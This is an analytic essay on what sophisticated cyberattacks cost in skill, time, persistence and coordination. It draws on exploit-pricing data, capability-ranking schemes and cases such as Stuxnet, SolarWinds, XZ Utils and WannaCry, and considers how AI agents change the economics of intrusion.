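# Resource constraints on sophisticated cyberattacks and how AI alters them

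## How an intrusion works and what it demands of the attacker

An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer network, usually to steal information, extort money or break something. The people, groups and states that attempt it, called threat actors, range from teenagers to intelligence agencies. Most intruders get in through something left unsecured. A smaller number of intrusions are sophisticated, meaning that they take scarce skill, long planning and tailoring to one target. These have stayed rare partly because they require resources that are hard to come by: expert skill, working time, sustained attention and a team whose members can rely on one another. AI systems can now find software flaws and run parts of an intrusion by themselves, which is changing how scarce these resources are. The size of the change depends on what the work consists of, and much of it is tedious.

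### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, also includes weak procedures and internal controls, so a help desk that resets passwords for any caller who sounds confident would qualify. An exploit is the working code or procedure that uses a vulnerability. A flaw harms nobody until someone develops an exploit for it, which takes labour. A patch is the maker's fix for a flaw, and it protects only the machines where it is installed.

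A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the product's maker has not yet issued a fix, usually because it does not know of the flaw. Once a fix exists, the flaw becomes an n-day, and attackers can still use it against anyone who has not updated. Definitions differ slightly. NIST's *zero day attack* entry requires that the flaw be previously unknown. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) requires only that somebody exploited it before a patch was public, and Google's count of 90 zero-days in 2025 uses that definition. A flaw that the maker has known about for a month but not yet fixed can therefore count as a zero-day under Google's definition but not under NIST's.

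Counts of exploited flaws also don't measure how often attackers use each one. Google's incident-response firm Mandiant looked at 138 exploited vulnerabilities disclosed in 2023 and found that attackers had used 70% of them as zero-days, according to TechRadar's *Attackers are getting worryingly good at exploiting zero-days, Google Mandiant says*. The share of attacks that used zero-days could be much lower, because attackers can use one n-day in thousands of break-ins and a carefully guarded zero-day in only a handful.

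### One intrusion, start to finish

A hypothetical company that makes industrial pumps has 400 employees, three of whom look after the computers. A criminal group wants to lock the company's files and demand a ransom.

The group begins with reconnaissance, learning what the company does, which of its systems face the internet, and who works there. To get in, it might exploit an unpatched device that lets staff connect from home, call the help desk and impersonate an employee, or buy access from another group that already has it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025 began with exploits, 11% with voice phishing (deception by telephone), and 6% with email phishing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* gives a similar figure from Verizon's latest annual report, in which 31% of breaches began with exploits, up from 20% a year earlier.

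The first machine intruders get into is rarely the one they need. If it is a sales clerk's laptop, they have to get from the clerk's limited permissions to an administrator's, and move between machines until they reach the servers that hold the pump designs, the accounts and the backups. They go after the backups because a company that can restore its files has less reason to pay. They also have to stay hidden throughout, since an alert administrator can undo a week's work by disconnecting a machine. Finally, they have to use what they have gained. For a ransom, that means bargaining with the victim and collecting the money. A spy would have to read the stolen files, which may take longer than any other step.

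Security specialists have formal models of how an intrusion works. MITRE, a US non-profit, keeps a catalogue of attacker behaviour called ATT&CK, organised under 15 goals, from reconnaissance to "impact". The version released in April 2026 lists 222 techniques and 475 sub-techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). In an earlier model, *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), three employees of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, divided an intrusion into seven stages. They called the sequence a kill chain because the attacker has to complete every stage, so the defender can stop the intrusion by blocking any one of them.

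As a hypothetical example, if each of seven stages independently has an 80% chance of success, the whole chain succeeds with probability 0.8⁷, or about 21%. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.79¹⁰, or about 91%. An attacker with the resources to keep trying is therefore much more likely to succeed than one without them.

Hutchins and colleagues counter that the ten attempts are not really separate. Attackers reuse tools and infrastructure to keep costs down, and the defender learns from each failure what to look for next time. Hutchins and colleagues conclude that such attackers have no inherent advantage. That holds for a defence contractor with analysts who study every failed attempt, but it is harder to believe of the pump company, where nobody will study them.

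### Where the work gets stuck

The best public record of the labour behind attacks like this one comes from Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang. In early 2022 a Ukrainian researcher leaked nearly two years of its internal chats. Criminologists who went through 168,740 of the messages found that the gang was structured like a typical hierarchical company, according to The Nightly's *Conti leaks*. The chats show four constraints: time, expertise, persistence and coordination.

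**Time** means both working hours, which the group has to pay for, and calendar time, which is how long an opportunity lasts. Krebs on Security (2022) found that Conti had 62 people on its payroll in mid-July 2021 and 87 salaried employees by the end of that month, most of them earning $1,000 to $2,000 a month. At the middle of that range, 87 salaries come to about $130,000 a month, before counting the coders who earned several times more. Calendar time matters because the opportunity can close. At the pump company, someone may install the missing patch on Thursday. Conti kept its intruders on call through weekends and the New Year holiday because one person's absence could decide whether the victim shut a breach down in time, according to Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group* (2022).

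Exploits also take time to develop. The RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, got access to more than 200 real vulnerabilities and their exploits from 2002 to 2016. Once someone had found a flaw, developing a working exploit took a median of 22 days, according to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017). The flaws went undetected for 6.9 years on average. An attacker with a good zero-day could therefore spend three weeks on preparation without losing much of the opportunity, whereas with an n-day the same three weeks might use up most of it.

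**Expertise** is scarce because it is divided into specialisms. Someone who can take a program apart to find a flaw seldom also knows how a company's network fits together, and neither skill necessarily makes a person good at extorting money. Check Point Research found that Conti had separate groups for writing malware, disguising it, testing it against security products, running servers, breaking into networks and negotiating. Recruiters complained of being swamped with irrelevant candidates.

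Not every intrusion needs the rarest skills. Rob Joyce, who then ran the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency (NSA), said in a 2016 talk that zero-days are overrated and that, for big corporate networks, "persistence and focus will get you in without a zero ..." (The Register, 2016). Recent data are consistent with this. Charrier and colleagues attributed nine of the 90 zero-days in 2025 to groups that were probably or certainly after money. Few people can build the most advanced attacks, though. Several attacks on mobile phones that year chained three or more vulnerabilities together to achieve one objective.

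**Persistence**, in Joyce's sense, is the patience to continue through failed attempts and boring work. A Conti manager known as Bentley told a new hire that the work was "generally not difficult, but monotonous". Microsoft updated its built-in antivirus about every four hours, so Bentley's team had to recheck the gang's software just as often. Krebs on Security describes burnout and high turnover among the lower ranks, which forced the gang to recruit constantly. Such fatigue and turnover among attackers have protected a fair number of companies that did little to protect themselves.

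"Persistence" also has a technical meaning. MITRE defines it as an attacker's effort to keep a foothold in a network, and treats stealth as a separate goal. Keeping a foothold that survives a restart or a clean-up and goes unnoticed takes skill more than stamina. Spies need such footholds most. In the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time before anyone noticed was 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage, according to Kutscher, and one espionage tool went unnoticed for nearly 400 days. These figures cover only intrusions that were eventually found, so the true medians are probably longer.

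**Coordination** means dividing the work among people without errors, leaks or delay, and Conti was bad at it. Several times a week, staff begged their managers to pay overdue bills for servers and web addresses. In September 2020 the gang forgot to renew one address and probably lost control of a batch of infected machines as a result. Secrecy also slowed the work. Recruiters removed names from CVs so that managers would not learn whom they were hiring, and at least one programmer apparently did not know he was building criminal software. Each additional person still increased the risk of a leak, and the gang's chats did eventually leak.

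Coordination has also become much easier recently, for reasons that seem to have little to do with AI. Many criminal groups now specialise, with one breaking in and another deploying the ransomware. Kutscher reports that the median delay at this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the original break-in. A shorter delay is therefore weak evidence that attackers are using AI, unless better organisation has been ruled out.

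### What labour alone does not supply

More than 40 states have publicly set up some kind of military cyber command. In *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, Max Smeets (2022), a scholar of military cyber operations, argues that there is still little appreciation of the time and resources an effective one requires. He divides what a state needs into people, exploits, toolset, infrastructure and organisational structure, only some of which are labour.

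Attackers with money can buy capabilities they lack the skill to build. Commercial surveillance vendors sell ready-made access to phones, and in 2025 Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-days to these firms and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups. Attackers also need infrastructure, meaning servers, web addresses and accounts that do not lead back to them, and criminals pay extra for it. Security companies would not knowingly sell Conti the products it wanted to test against, so in at least one case the gang bought through a middleman who charged a hefty premium.

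Attackers also need inside knowledge of the target. Joyce said that his unit takes the time to understand a network, perhaps better than the people who designed it, according to eWeek. The intruders who wiped computers at the Sands casino company in 2014 understood its network poorly, which limited how far their destructive code spread. Industrial equipment is an extreme case. Ersin Uzun, a cybersecurity researcher, says in Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks* that attacking it takes deep knowledge of the particular site, which AI tools alone may not have. The group needs to find the pump company's backups to ransom it, but would need to know how the company's machines make pumps to make them produce faulty ones.

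The last input is tolerance of legal risk. Some Conti members romanticised the job, while others admitted that they were afraid and wanted out. A group whose government leaves it alone can take risks that a student in Manchester cannot. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, suggests that professional ethics are another restraint. He argues in Schneier on Security's *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* that the long process of learning a dangerous skill also instils a professional code, which is why murderous doctors are so rare. If he is right, a tool that supplies the ability without the training lets people attack without acquiring that code. His argument is plausible, but he supports it with analogies rather than data.

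### Sophistication is not harm

Intruders broke into the British telecoms company TalkTalk more than once in 2015, and the company called one of the breaches "sophisticated and coordinated". Police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old. At least one of the break-ins used an old technique that basic precautions would have stopped, and TalkTalk received the largest fine its regulator had ever issued. In the same year, the security firm Kaspersky exposed the Equation Group, very probably part of the NSA, which could hide its code in a hard drive's built-in software so that even wiping the drive would not remove it. Researchers believe the group used that technique only five times.

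Both cases come from the Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations*, which argues for judging sophistication by how attackers obtain and test their tools, how well they keep their operations separate, how fast they move, how many mistakes they make and how ambitious the mission is, rather than by whether they succeed. Schemes that rank attackers by capability build on similar signs. How much damage an attack does is a separate question from how sophisticated it is. Most of the labour behind Conti was routine, but its attack on Ireland's health service in May 2021 disrupted hospitals, took four months to repair fully and cost an estimated $600 million or more.

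It is hard to judge attackers' capabilities from the public record. Victims have reason to exaggerate an attack's sophistication, so that customers and insurers don't think they were careless, and security firms get attention for frightening discoveries. Capable attackers, meanwhile, use the least sophisticated tool that will do the job, because it saves money and reveals less. The Belfer Center paper calls this the conservation of sophistication, and it makes a crude attack poor evidence that the attacker could do no better.

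### AI agents and the price of their work

A language model is a program trained on a huge amount of text to produce more text, including computer code. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can act as well as write. The model proposes an action, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, and the loop repeats, sometimes for thousands of steps. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are chunks of text somewhat shorter than an average English word. Providers usually charge by the million tokens, with separate rates for reading and writing. Long tasks get expensive because the model must reread much of its history at each step, although providers discount text that it has already processed.

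This makes it possible to put a price on a machine's work, which is hard to do for a criminal's. With invented numbers again, if an attempt uses 20 million tokens at an average of $5 per million, it costs $100. If one attempt in four succeeds, each success costs $400 on average. The average cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success, so cheaper tokens or a better model will lower it. Someone who runs a model on their own hardware pays for machines and electricity instead. This calculation leaves out the work of setting up the agent, the servers it works through and the risk that failed attempts alert the victim. Economists have modelled whether an attack is worth making at a given price.

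An AI agent can work through the night without getting bored, and an attacker can run more copies of it without recruiting anyone. But it may still lack knowledge of industrial equipment such as pumps, and its owner still risks prison. Because an intrusion needs nearly all of its inputs at once, making one easier to obtain helps only until another runs out. Attackers run out of different things: the teenager lacks expertise, while Conti lacked staff who would stay and managers who paid the bills. The question is therefore which constraints AI has loosened, for whom, and by how much.

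## What past operations and exploit prices show about the cost of sophistication

Knowing how tight these constraints were when people did all the work helps us judge how far AI has loosened them. No government or criminal group has published what its cyberattacks cost, so the public evidence consists mostly of operations that investigators later analyzed, along with some data on what exploits cost to make and what they sell for.

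### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a worm (a program that spreads by itself), damaged uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. David Sanger of The New York Times traced it to a joint American and Israeli programme that began in 2006, so the attackers had worked on it for about four years when security researchers found it in the summer of 2010.

Programming was a small part of the work behind Stuxnet. Analysts at the security firm Symantec estimated that the code took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. Even at $250,000 a year each, those developers would have cost no more than $1.25 million. But the attackers also had four Windows zero-days and signing certificates stolen from two Taiwanese companies, and they needed a way to get the worm into a plant that was not connected to the internet. In *To kill a centrifuge*, Ralph Langner, a specialist in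 industrial control systems, describes two sabotage routines, one that raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges and one that changed the speed of their rotors. He estimated that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, mostly for the pressure routine, which the attackers would have had to test on a working copy of the equipment with real uranium gas.

*Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Slayton, 2017) compares what Stuxnet cost each side. Slayton concludes that the attackers probably spent far more than Iran did, and that skilled labour accounted for most of the spending on both sides. The attackers' main expense was intelligence. Engineers pass on much of what they know about running an industrial plant without writing it down, so hackers can't steal it from a computer and the attackers have to send spies. Slayton estimates that the operation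 delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months, whereas Obama administration officials had told the journalist David Sanger that the delay was 18 months to two years.

Her result covers only cost. She also estimates that both sides valued what was at stake at roughly a hundred times what they spent, so the expense probably had little influence on the decision. Brandon Valeriano, who reviewed her work for ISSF, a forum for security scholars, suggested that the payoff may matter more than how the cost of an enormous operation compares with that of rather cheap defences.

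The available dollar figures are rough. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, cites a reported $300 million that the Bush administration authorised for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. He notes in *A Cyber Disagreement*, an exchange of letters with Kello, that this sum leaves out the staff, equipment and experience that the American and Israeli agencies had already paid for. It also covered "joint covert projects" in general, so Stuxnet's own cost could have been higher or lower. The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported in 2024 that developing Stuxnet had cost between $1 billion and $2 billion. Estimates also disagree on whether the attacker or the defender paid more, with another cost model having the defender spend seven dollars for each dollar of the attacker's.

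Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) argues that Stuxnet supports the view that the internet favours strong countries over weak ones. Lindsay reasons that turning a break-in into a weapon that does a particular kind of physical damage is so complex that only strong states could manage it, and even they gained only a marginal advantage. Many officials at the time believed the internet favoured weak countries, because attacking was getting easier, defending was getting harder and attackers could stay anonymous. Natanz was not well defended, and Lindsay notes in his letter that the Iranians relied on default passwords and had left known flaws unpatched. The attackers still spent years on planning and reconnaissance, and they settled for making enrichment less efficient when they might have caused a catastrophic breakdown. Lindsay takes this restraint as a sign that they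 were worried about getting caught.

This is a good argument about precise, secret sabotage of a guarded plant, but it rests on one operation. An attacker who didn't care about precision or secrecy would need far fewer resources. Lucas Kello, on the other side of the exchange, used the same case as evidence that cyber weapons were transforming international security.

Expertise was the tightest of the four constraints on Stuxnet. The attackers needed people who understood Windows, industrial controllers and centrifuge physics. They also needed facts about the Natanz plant that only its staff knew, which they couldn't get by hiring outside experts. Coordinating several secret agencies across two governments must also have been hard, but the agencies already existed.

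### SolarWinds

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors computer networks. Intruders altered an Orion update so that customers who installed it also installed a backdoor, a hidden way into their systems. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

SolarWinds first dated the break-in to September 2019 but later found signs of it from January of that year. The intruders made harmless changes in the autumn to test whether anyone would notice. Customers began to receive the backdoor in March 2020, and the security firm FireEye discovered it that December. The operation therefore lasted between 15 months and almost two years.

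Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in early 2021 that the SolarWinds attack had probably taken more than 1,000 engineers. He did not explain how Microsoft arrived at that number, and Microsoft, as a victim, had a reason to portray the attackers as formidable. The number seems too high for the people who wrote the backdoor, but it is more believable if it includes everyone who ran servers, broke into individual customers' networks and read the stolen data. The skills involved are easier to establish than the headcount. The attack needed people who understood how SolarWinds assembled its software, people who could write code that looked like the company's own, and others who knew how large organisations manage logins to their cloud services, which is how the intruders got into victims' email.

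Up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers installed the backdoor. The White House counted about 100 companies and nine federal agencies that the intruders went on to compromise, roughly 0.6% of those they could have entered. The intruders may have lacked the staff to do more, but it is at least as likely that they held back to avoid discovery. The backdoor lay dormant for up to two weeks after installation, and the intruders removed their tools from SolarWinds' systems in June 2020 without being forced out.

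The attackers had good reason to be careful, because discovery by one victim could expose them at all the others. FireEye's staff noticed that someone had registered an unfamiliar phone to an employee's account, and their investigation exposed the entire campaign. Each additional victim meant more operators who had to keep to the same discipline, and a lapse by any of them could end the whole operation. That makes coordination the tightest constraint here, although a shortage of skilled operators would have produced much the same pattern.

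### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a file compression package that comes with most versions of Linux. For years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts, which nobody has tied to real people, complained that updates were too slow and pressed Collin to share control. He replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. By early 2023 Tan was issuing releases. In February 2024 Tan issued one with a backdoor that would have let whoever held a secret key take over a large number of servers.

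Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor after noticing that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should have. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, when the backdoor had reached test versions of some major Linux systems but hardly any versions that businesses relied on.

Nobody has publicly identified who planted the XZ Utils backdoor, so the size of the team is a guess. The backdoor was technically excellent and the social engineering required a different talent, which suggests a few people, though one very able person could have done both. About 28 months passed between Jia Tan's first contribution and the backdoor. One developer working full-time for that long at $200,000 a year would cost under $500,000, and the visible work looks part-time.

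An operation that might have given the attackers access to servers all over the world therefore cost far less than Stuxnet. Its tightest constraint was patience. Somebody spent more than two years doing dull and mostly legitimate maintenance with no guarantee that it would work. A bigger team could have befriended the maintainers of ten projects at once, but it could not have earned Collin's trust much faster.

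### The operations nobody found

Freund's discovery involved a lot of luck, so similar backdoors may have gone unnoticed. Historians can study only the attacks that someone discovered, and these aren't a random sample. The attackers who stay hidden may be the most careful and best funded, in which case the known cases understate what the best attackers spend. Or the hidden operations may be small and cheap, in which case the famous cases overstate the usual cost. Discovery can also take years. Symantec identified an early version of Stuxnet only in 2013, although someone had submitted it to a public malware-scanning service in 2007.

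Failed attempts add to the average cost of a success, but abandoned operations leave little trace, so outsiders rarely know how many failures a state has had. An agency may have approached five software maintainers before one gave in. Analysts who estimate a team's size from its code also can't see the spies, translators and lawyers who supported it. Nearly all the costs quoted for these operations are outsiders' estimates, and a tenfold error in either direction would not be surprising.

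### WannaCry and the leaked exploit

On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry began locking files and demanding ransoms. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. The British health department later estimated the cost to the National Health Service at £92 million. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

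WannaCry spread using EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the NSA had developed. Three former NSA operators told The New York Times in 2019 that analysts had spent almost a year finding the flaw and writing the exploit. Early versions crashed many machines. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the exploit and published it on 14 April 2017. WannaCry appeared 28 days later, and its makers did not have to repeat the NSA's work of finding the flaw and writing an exploit for it.

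The spread of EternalBlue suggests that complexity does not confine serious attacks to strong states. The North Korean hackers behind WannaCry were experienced, having stolen $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank the year before. But ordinary criminals also picked up EternalBlue within weeks of its leak. The security firm Proofpoint found that one group had been using it to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers even before WannaCry appeared. The month after WannaCry, Russian military intelligence built EternalBlue into NotPetya, which destroyed data at companies around the world and caused $10 billion in damage, according to a White House estimate.

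Even without a leak, attackers who use an exploit risk giving it to the victim. Symantec reported in 2019 that a Chinese group had used versions of the NSA's tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Its analysts thought the group might have reconstructed the tools after observing an NSA attack.

The leak did not supply everything WannaCry's makers needed. They had no workable way to tell which victims had paid, so paying rarely recovered anyone's files. Word of this spread, and they collected roughly $140,000. The worm also checked for a web address that nobody owned, and it stopped spreading when Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, registered the address for about $10. Microsoft had issued a patch 59 days before the outbreak, so the exploit was an n-day by then and every victim had left machines unpatched.

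Lindsay's argument still holds in a narrower form. Whoever develops a capability first needs the expertise, but people who copy it may need almost none. Copying EternalBlue let them do indiscriminate damage on a huge scale, though it would not have let them covertly adjust a centrifuge.

### What an exploit costs to make

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) has the best data on production costs. This RAND study is the source of the figures for how long an exploit takes to develop (22 days) and how long its flaw stays secret (6.9 years). Its data came from a single research group, which the study calls BUSBY. Some of the group's members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The group shared information on 207 exploits and withheld another 20 to 30 as too sensitive.

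The 22-day figure is the median for 159 of these exploits. It measures the time from when a researcher judged a flaw worth exploiting to when the exploit worked reliably. Times ranged from one day to 955. Nearly a third of the exploits took a week or less, and about a tenth took more than 90 days. Developers set some of the slow ones aside while they did other things.

The count leaves out the time spent searching for the flaw, which BUSBY did not record. Ablon and Bogart asked six teams and individuals how long the search takes, and the typical answer was around a month. To estimate the labour cost, they took a salary of $150,000, added 40% for the employer's other costs and divided by 261 working days, which gives about $805 a day. A month of searching and 22 days of development come to about 37 working days, so the labour costs roughly $29,900.

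Ablon and Bogart call this a floor, since it excludes equipment, upkeep and failed searches. Their appendix on the researchers' careers allows a rough guess at the real cost. BUSBY's 21 exploit developers stayed active for 3.85 years on average, or about 81 years in total. If they produced all 207 exploits, each developer finished about 2.6 a year, whereas at 37 days per exploit each could have finished seven. At $210,000 a year in salary and overheads, each exploit would have cost around $80,000. This estimate is crude, because some of the developers presumably had other duties and counting the withheld exploits would lower the figure a little. Still, it suggests that failed searches and upkeep cost more than the successful work.

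The 6.9 years is an average life expectancy. Ablon and Bogart had to estimate it because many of the flaws were still secret when the data ended in March 2016. They fitted a survival model to the 127 exploits with good enough dates, which gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.39 to 8.84 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, while another quarter should last more than nine and a half years. No type of flaw or software was clearly linked to a longer life, but the sample was too small to rule out a difference.

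The study also estimated how often other people found the same flaws. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the stockpile. The share was 0.87% over 90 days and about 40% over the full 14 years. The annual figure fits poorly with the estimated life expectancy. The survival model assumes a constant risk of discovery, so an average life of 6.9 years implies a risk of about 13% a year, more than twice the reported rate. The two numbers come from different subsets and methods. The life expectancy is a fitted average, and the 5.76% is a median across years that varied a lot. A reasonable range for the annual risk is 5% to 15%.

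Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* also cautions that the sample is small and possibly unusual, and that the study measured how often flaws became public. Governments deciding whether to keep a flaw secret would rather know how often a rival finds it and says nothing. Another study by RAND used records of publicly catalogued flaws and found much shorter lives. Even flaws in business IT infrastructure, one of the longest-lived categories, lasted an average of 1,115 days, or about three years. That is less than half of BUSBY's figure, perhaps because BUSBY's people were good at finding flaws that others missed.

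Before AI, attackers could afford to make a single exploit, and it usually lasted long enough to justify the work. The 21 people were the scarce resource. Both points depend on how quickly others find the same flaws, and AI matters most through its effect on that speed.

### What an exploit sells for

Exploit brokers buy from researchers and sell mainly to governments, and some publish what they will pay. In 2019, Zerodium advertised up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without its owner touching anything. In 2024, its competitor Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for the equivalent on an iPhone. The Russian broker Operation Zero offered up to $20 million for phone exploits in 2023.

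Most exploits sell for far less. Ablon and Bogart found that government buyers in about 2016 usually paid between $50,000 and $100,000, and up to $300,000 for some. An exploit for the Flash media player sold for $30,000 to $50,000 on the criminal market. Companies paid an average of only $300 to $650 for reports of flaws in their own products through the main reporting platforms. Those flaws were often minor, and the companies wanted a description of the problem, while governments and criminals wanted a finished tool.

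Published exploit prices are an unreliable guide to the cost of production. An "up to" price is an offer, and no public register records completed sales. Brokers also have reason to advertise high prices, which attract sellers and journalists. Several people in the trade told Ablon and Bogart that it was common to exaggerate prices to anyone who might publish them. But one firm said it charged three to five times Zerodium's listed prices, so a published price could be above or below what a buyer paid in a particular sale.

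The price also depends on how badly the buyer wants the exploit and on the terms of sale. The FBI reportedly paid about $1 million in 2016 for a way into a single locked iPhone, and Ablon and Bogart suspect that urgency pushed the price up. Emails leaked from the Italian spyware company Hacking Team show that it bought a Flash exploit for $45,000 in instalments, which left the seller with part of the risk that someone would patch the flaw.

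Ablon and Bogart conclude that most of what a buyer pays for an exploit reflects scarcity and the exploit's value to whoever holds it, rather than labour. This holds if the labour costs $30,000. If it costs nearer $80,000, the $50,000 to $100,000 that governments ordinarily pay seems to be mostly wages, and the scarcity premium applies mainly to phone exploits. AI that does the work should lower a price made up of wages, but it would lower a price set by scarcity only if it found enough new flaws to end the shortage.

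Phone exploits have become much more expensive since Ablon and Bogart reported in 2017 that even complete iPhone exploits rarely fetched $1 million. Better defences are probably part of the reason, since an attack on a phone may now have to chain several flaws together. But more governments are also buying exploits, and prices alone can't separate the two effects.

### Why money does not buy a capability

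Smeets argues in his book *No Shortcuts* (2022) that most governments can't build a serious hacking force, even if they have a few million dollars to spend on exploits. In his view, people matter most. A force needs developers, testers, system administrators and operators, as well as linguists, lawyers and people who can decide which targets are worth the effort. Military pay makes the technical staff hard to recruit and even harder to keep.

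Infrastructure is a further obstacle. Smeets distinguishes the servers and accounts that an attacker uses for one operation, and usually has to discard afterwards, from the permanent facilities for preparation, which include databases of targets and replicas of their networks for training and testing. The copy of the Natanz equipment is an example of a permanent facility, and no broker sells anything like it. Someone also has to get the intelligence agencies, the military and the lawyers to work together, and money only partly helps with that.

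He also doubts that states can skip these stages by getting tools from allies or private firms. A tool comes without the experience of the people who built it. It may also stop working as soon as the target updates its software, and a buyer who can't repair it has to go back to the seller. Lindsay (2025), in *Age of Deception*, reaches a compatible conclusion from cases going back to the codebreakers of the Second World War. He finds that success depends less on sophisticated technology than on political context, and that hackers, like spies, rely on the support of clandestine organisations and on vulnerabilities in the institutions they target.

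The three big operations fit this account reasonably well. A shortage of exploits does not seem to have been the main difficulty in any of them, and the SolarWinds and XZ attackers got in by corrupting software that their victims already trusted. XZ Utils fits least well, because it may have needed hardly any organisation.

WannaCry poses a different problem for Smeets's account, which concerns armed forces that want to hit a chosen target at a chosen time, usually with legal oversight. Much of the organisation he describes exists to keep an operation under control, and an attacker who does not care about control can do without most of it. Commercial spyware firms will also sell a government fairly reliable access to individual phones, with upkeep included. The barriers he describes are therefore high for a state attempting an operation like the US and Israeli attack on Natanz, but much lower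 for one willing to cause indiscriminate damage.

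## How attackers are ranked by capability

To decide which attackers to defend against, security planners sort them into capability tiers based on skill, money, staff and access. A company that could keep out Conti might still have no chance against the agencies behind Stuxnet, and would waste a lot of money trying. Three of the main schemes come from a US defence panel, the RAND Corporation and a standards body. All three rely on structured expert judgement, in which specialists wrote definitions and sorted attackers from experience.

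### Tiers, levels and scales

A Defense Science Board task force of more than 20 specialists wrote *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* for the US Department of Defense in 2013. The report divides attackers into three classes by how they obtain the vulnerabilities they exploit, with two tiers in each class. Tiers I and II mostly exploit flaws that are already public. Tier I attackers run code others wrote, while Tier II attackers can write their own. Tiers III and IV find new flaws, and Tier IV does so in large, well-organised teams. Tiers V and VI create vulnerabilities in otherwise well-protected products, for example by tampering with hardware before it reaches the customer. Tier VI states also use bribery, blackmail and physical access, and can run many such operations at once.

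The task force's example of top-tier work comes from the Cold War. Soviet agents replaced a bar inside IBM electric typewriters with a near-identical part that transmitted almost every keystroke to a nearby listening post. Between 1976 and 1984, sixteen of these typewriters got into the US embassy in Moscow and the US mission in Leningrad. The Americans found out only through a tip from another intelligence service. Even then, a team of about 25 NSA engineers working six days a week needed several months to recover the machines and find the device.

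RAND (2024) built its scale for the narrower purpose of protecting the trained parameters of AI models from theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts and sorts operations into five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, defined by people, time and money. An OC1 operation is roughly what one person with limited security expertise could manage in several days on $1,000. An OC5 operation is comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on up to $1 billion, with infrastructure that a state has developed over decades. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses these definitions for protecting AI research secrets.

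The experts also scored how feasible each of 38 attack methods was at each level. Some gave ranges or comments instead of numbers, so the published scores are a rough centre of opinion rather than a true average. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This secrecy is a good reason to ask experts rather than count known attacks, but it also means outsiders can't check the answers.

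STIX is a standard format for exchanging information about threats between organisations. Its publisher, OASIS (2025), puts attackers' skill and resources on separate scales. The skill scale, called "sophistication", has seven values from "none" to "strategic", and the resource scale has six from "individual" to "government". OASIS separates them because a highly skilled attacker may have very little money, and a barely competent one may have the backing of an organised crime ring.

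| What the attacker does | Tier | Nearest OC level | STIX sophistication | Usual STIX resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs tools that others wrote | I | OC1: one person, several days, up to $1,000 | None, minimal or intermediate | Individual |
| Writes tools for known flaws | II | OC2: one person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Advanced | Individual |
| Finds unknown flaws | III | OC3: ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Expert | Team |
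| Finds unknown flaws in large professional teams | IV | OC4: 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Innovator | Organisation or government |
| Creates vulnerabilities in products | V | OC5: 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Strategic | Government |
| Adds spies and physical access, in many operations at once | VI | OC5 | No equivalent | Government |

The rows match only loosely. OC4 already includes spying and physical operations, which the Defense Science Board reserves for Tier VI. RAND also puts disgruntled employees at OC3 alongside famous criminal gangs, because an insider's access makes up for a lack of skill. Neither the tiers nor the STIX sophistication scale accounts for this. Because RAND rates operations, one government can appear at several levels. The leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a few operations worldwide reach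 OC5.

The XZ Utils backdoor fits these rankings worst of all. Its creator put a vulnerability into a product, which is Tier V work and "strategic" in STIX. Both definitions specify a state actor, but the visible work may have taken one patient person and less than $500,000, which is closer to OC3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found more evidence of this mismatch when they surveyed 20 experts in 2025. The experts rated software supply chain attacks as feasible even for OC1, because so much software depends on open-source components that are easy to tamper with. They still considered hardware tampering much harder for weak attackers, whereas the 2013 tiers put both kinds of tampering at the top.

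### What the schemes assume

All these schemes assume to some degree that skill, money and organisation rise together, so a highly skilled person working alone with little money would be hard to classify. RAND openly simplifies the three into one scale on which each level includes everything below it. STIX goes furthest in separating them, but its definition of an "innovator" still refers to well-funded professionals working in teams.

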